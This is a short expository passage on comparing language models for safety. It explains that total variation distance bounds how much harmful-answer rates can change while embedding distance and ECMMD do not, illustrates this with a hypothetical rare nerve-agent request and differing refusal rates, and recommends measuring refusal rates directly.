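A small total variation distance limits how much harm can change on average. Qiao and colleagues note that if every answer is scored between 0 and 1, two models' average scores on a prompt can differ by at most this distance. If the distance averages 0.001 over users' prompts, the share of harmful answers can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which could still mean 10,000 more harmful answers a day for a service that answers ten million requests daily. A small embedding distance does not limit harm in this way, because the vectors may hardly reflect the words that make an answer harmful.

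Dangerous requests can also be too rare to affect the average much. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks how to make a nerve agent, and A refuses 90% of these requests while B refuses 10%. If the models behave identically otherwise, the ECMMD is 0.0000128. It would be the same if the refusal rates were swapped, because the ECMMD doesn't measure which model refuses more. None of the 13 benchmarks in the 32-model study is a collection of harmful requests, so two models that are close on its map may still refuse very different harmful requests. To compare models on safety, a tester should send many dangerous requests to both and report each model's refusal rate, with a confidence interval for the difference.
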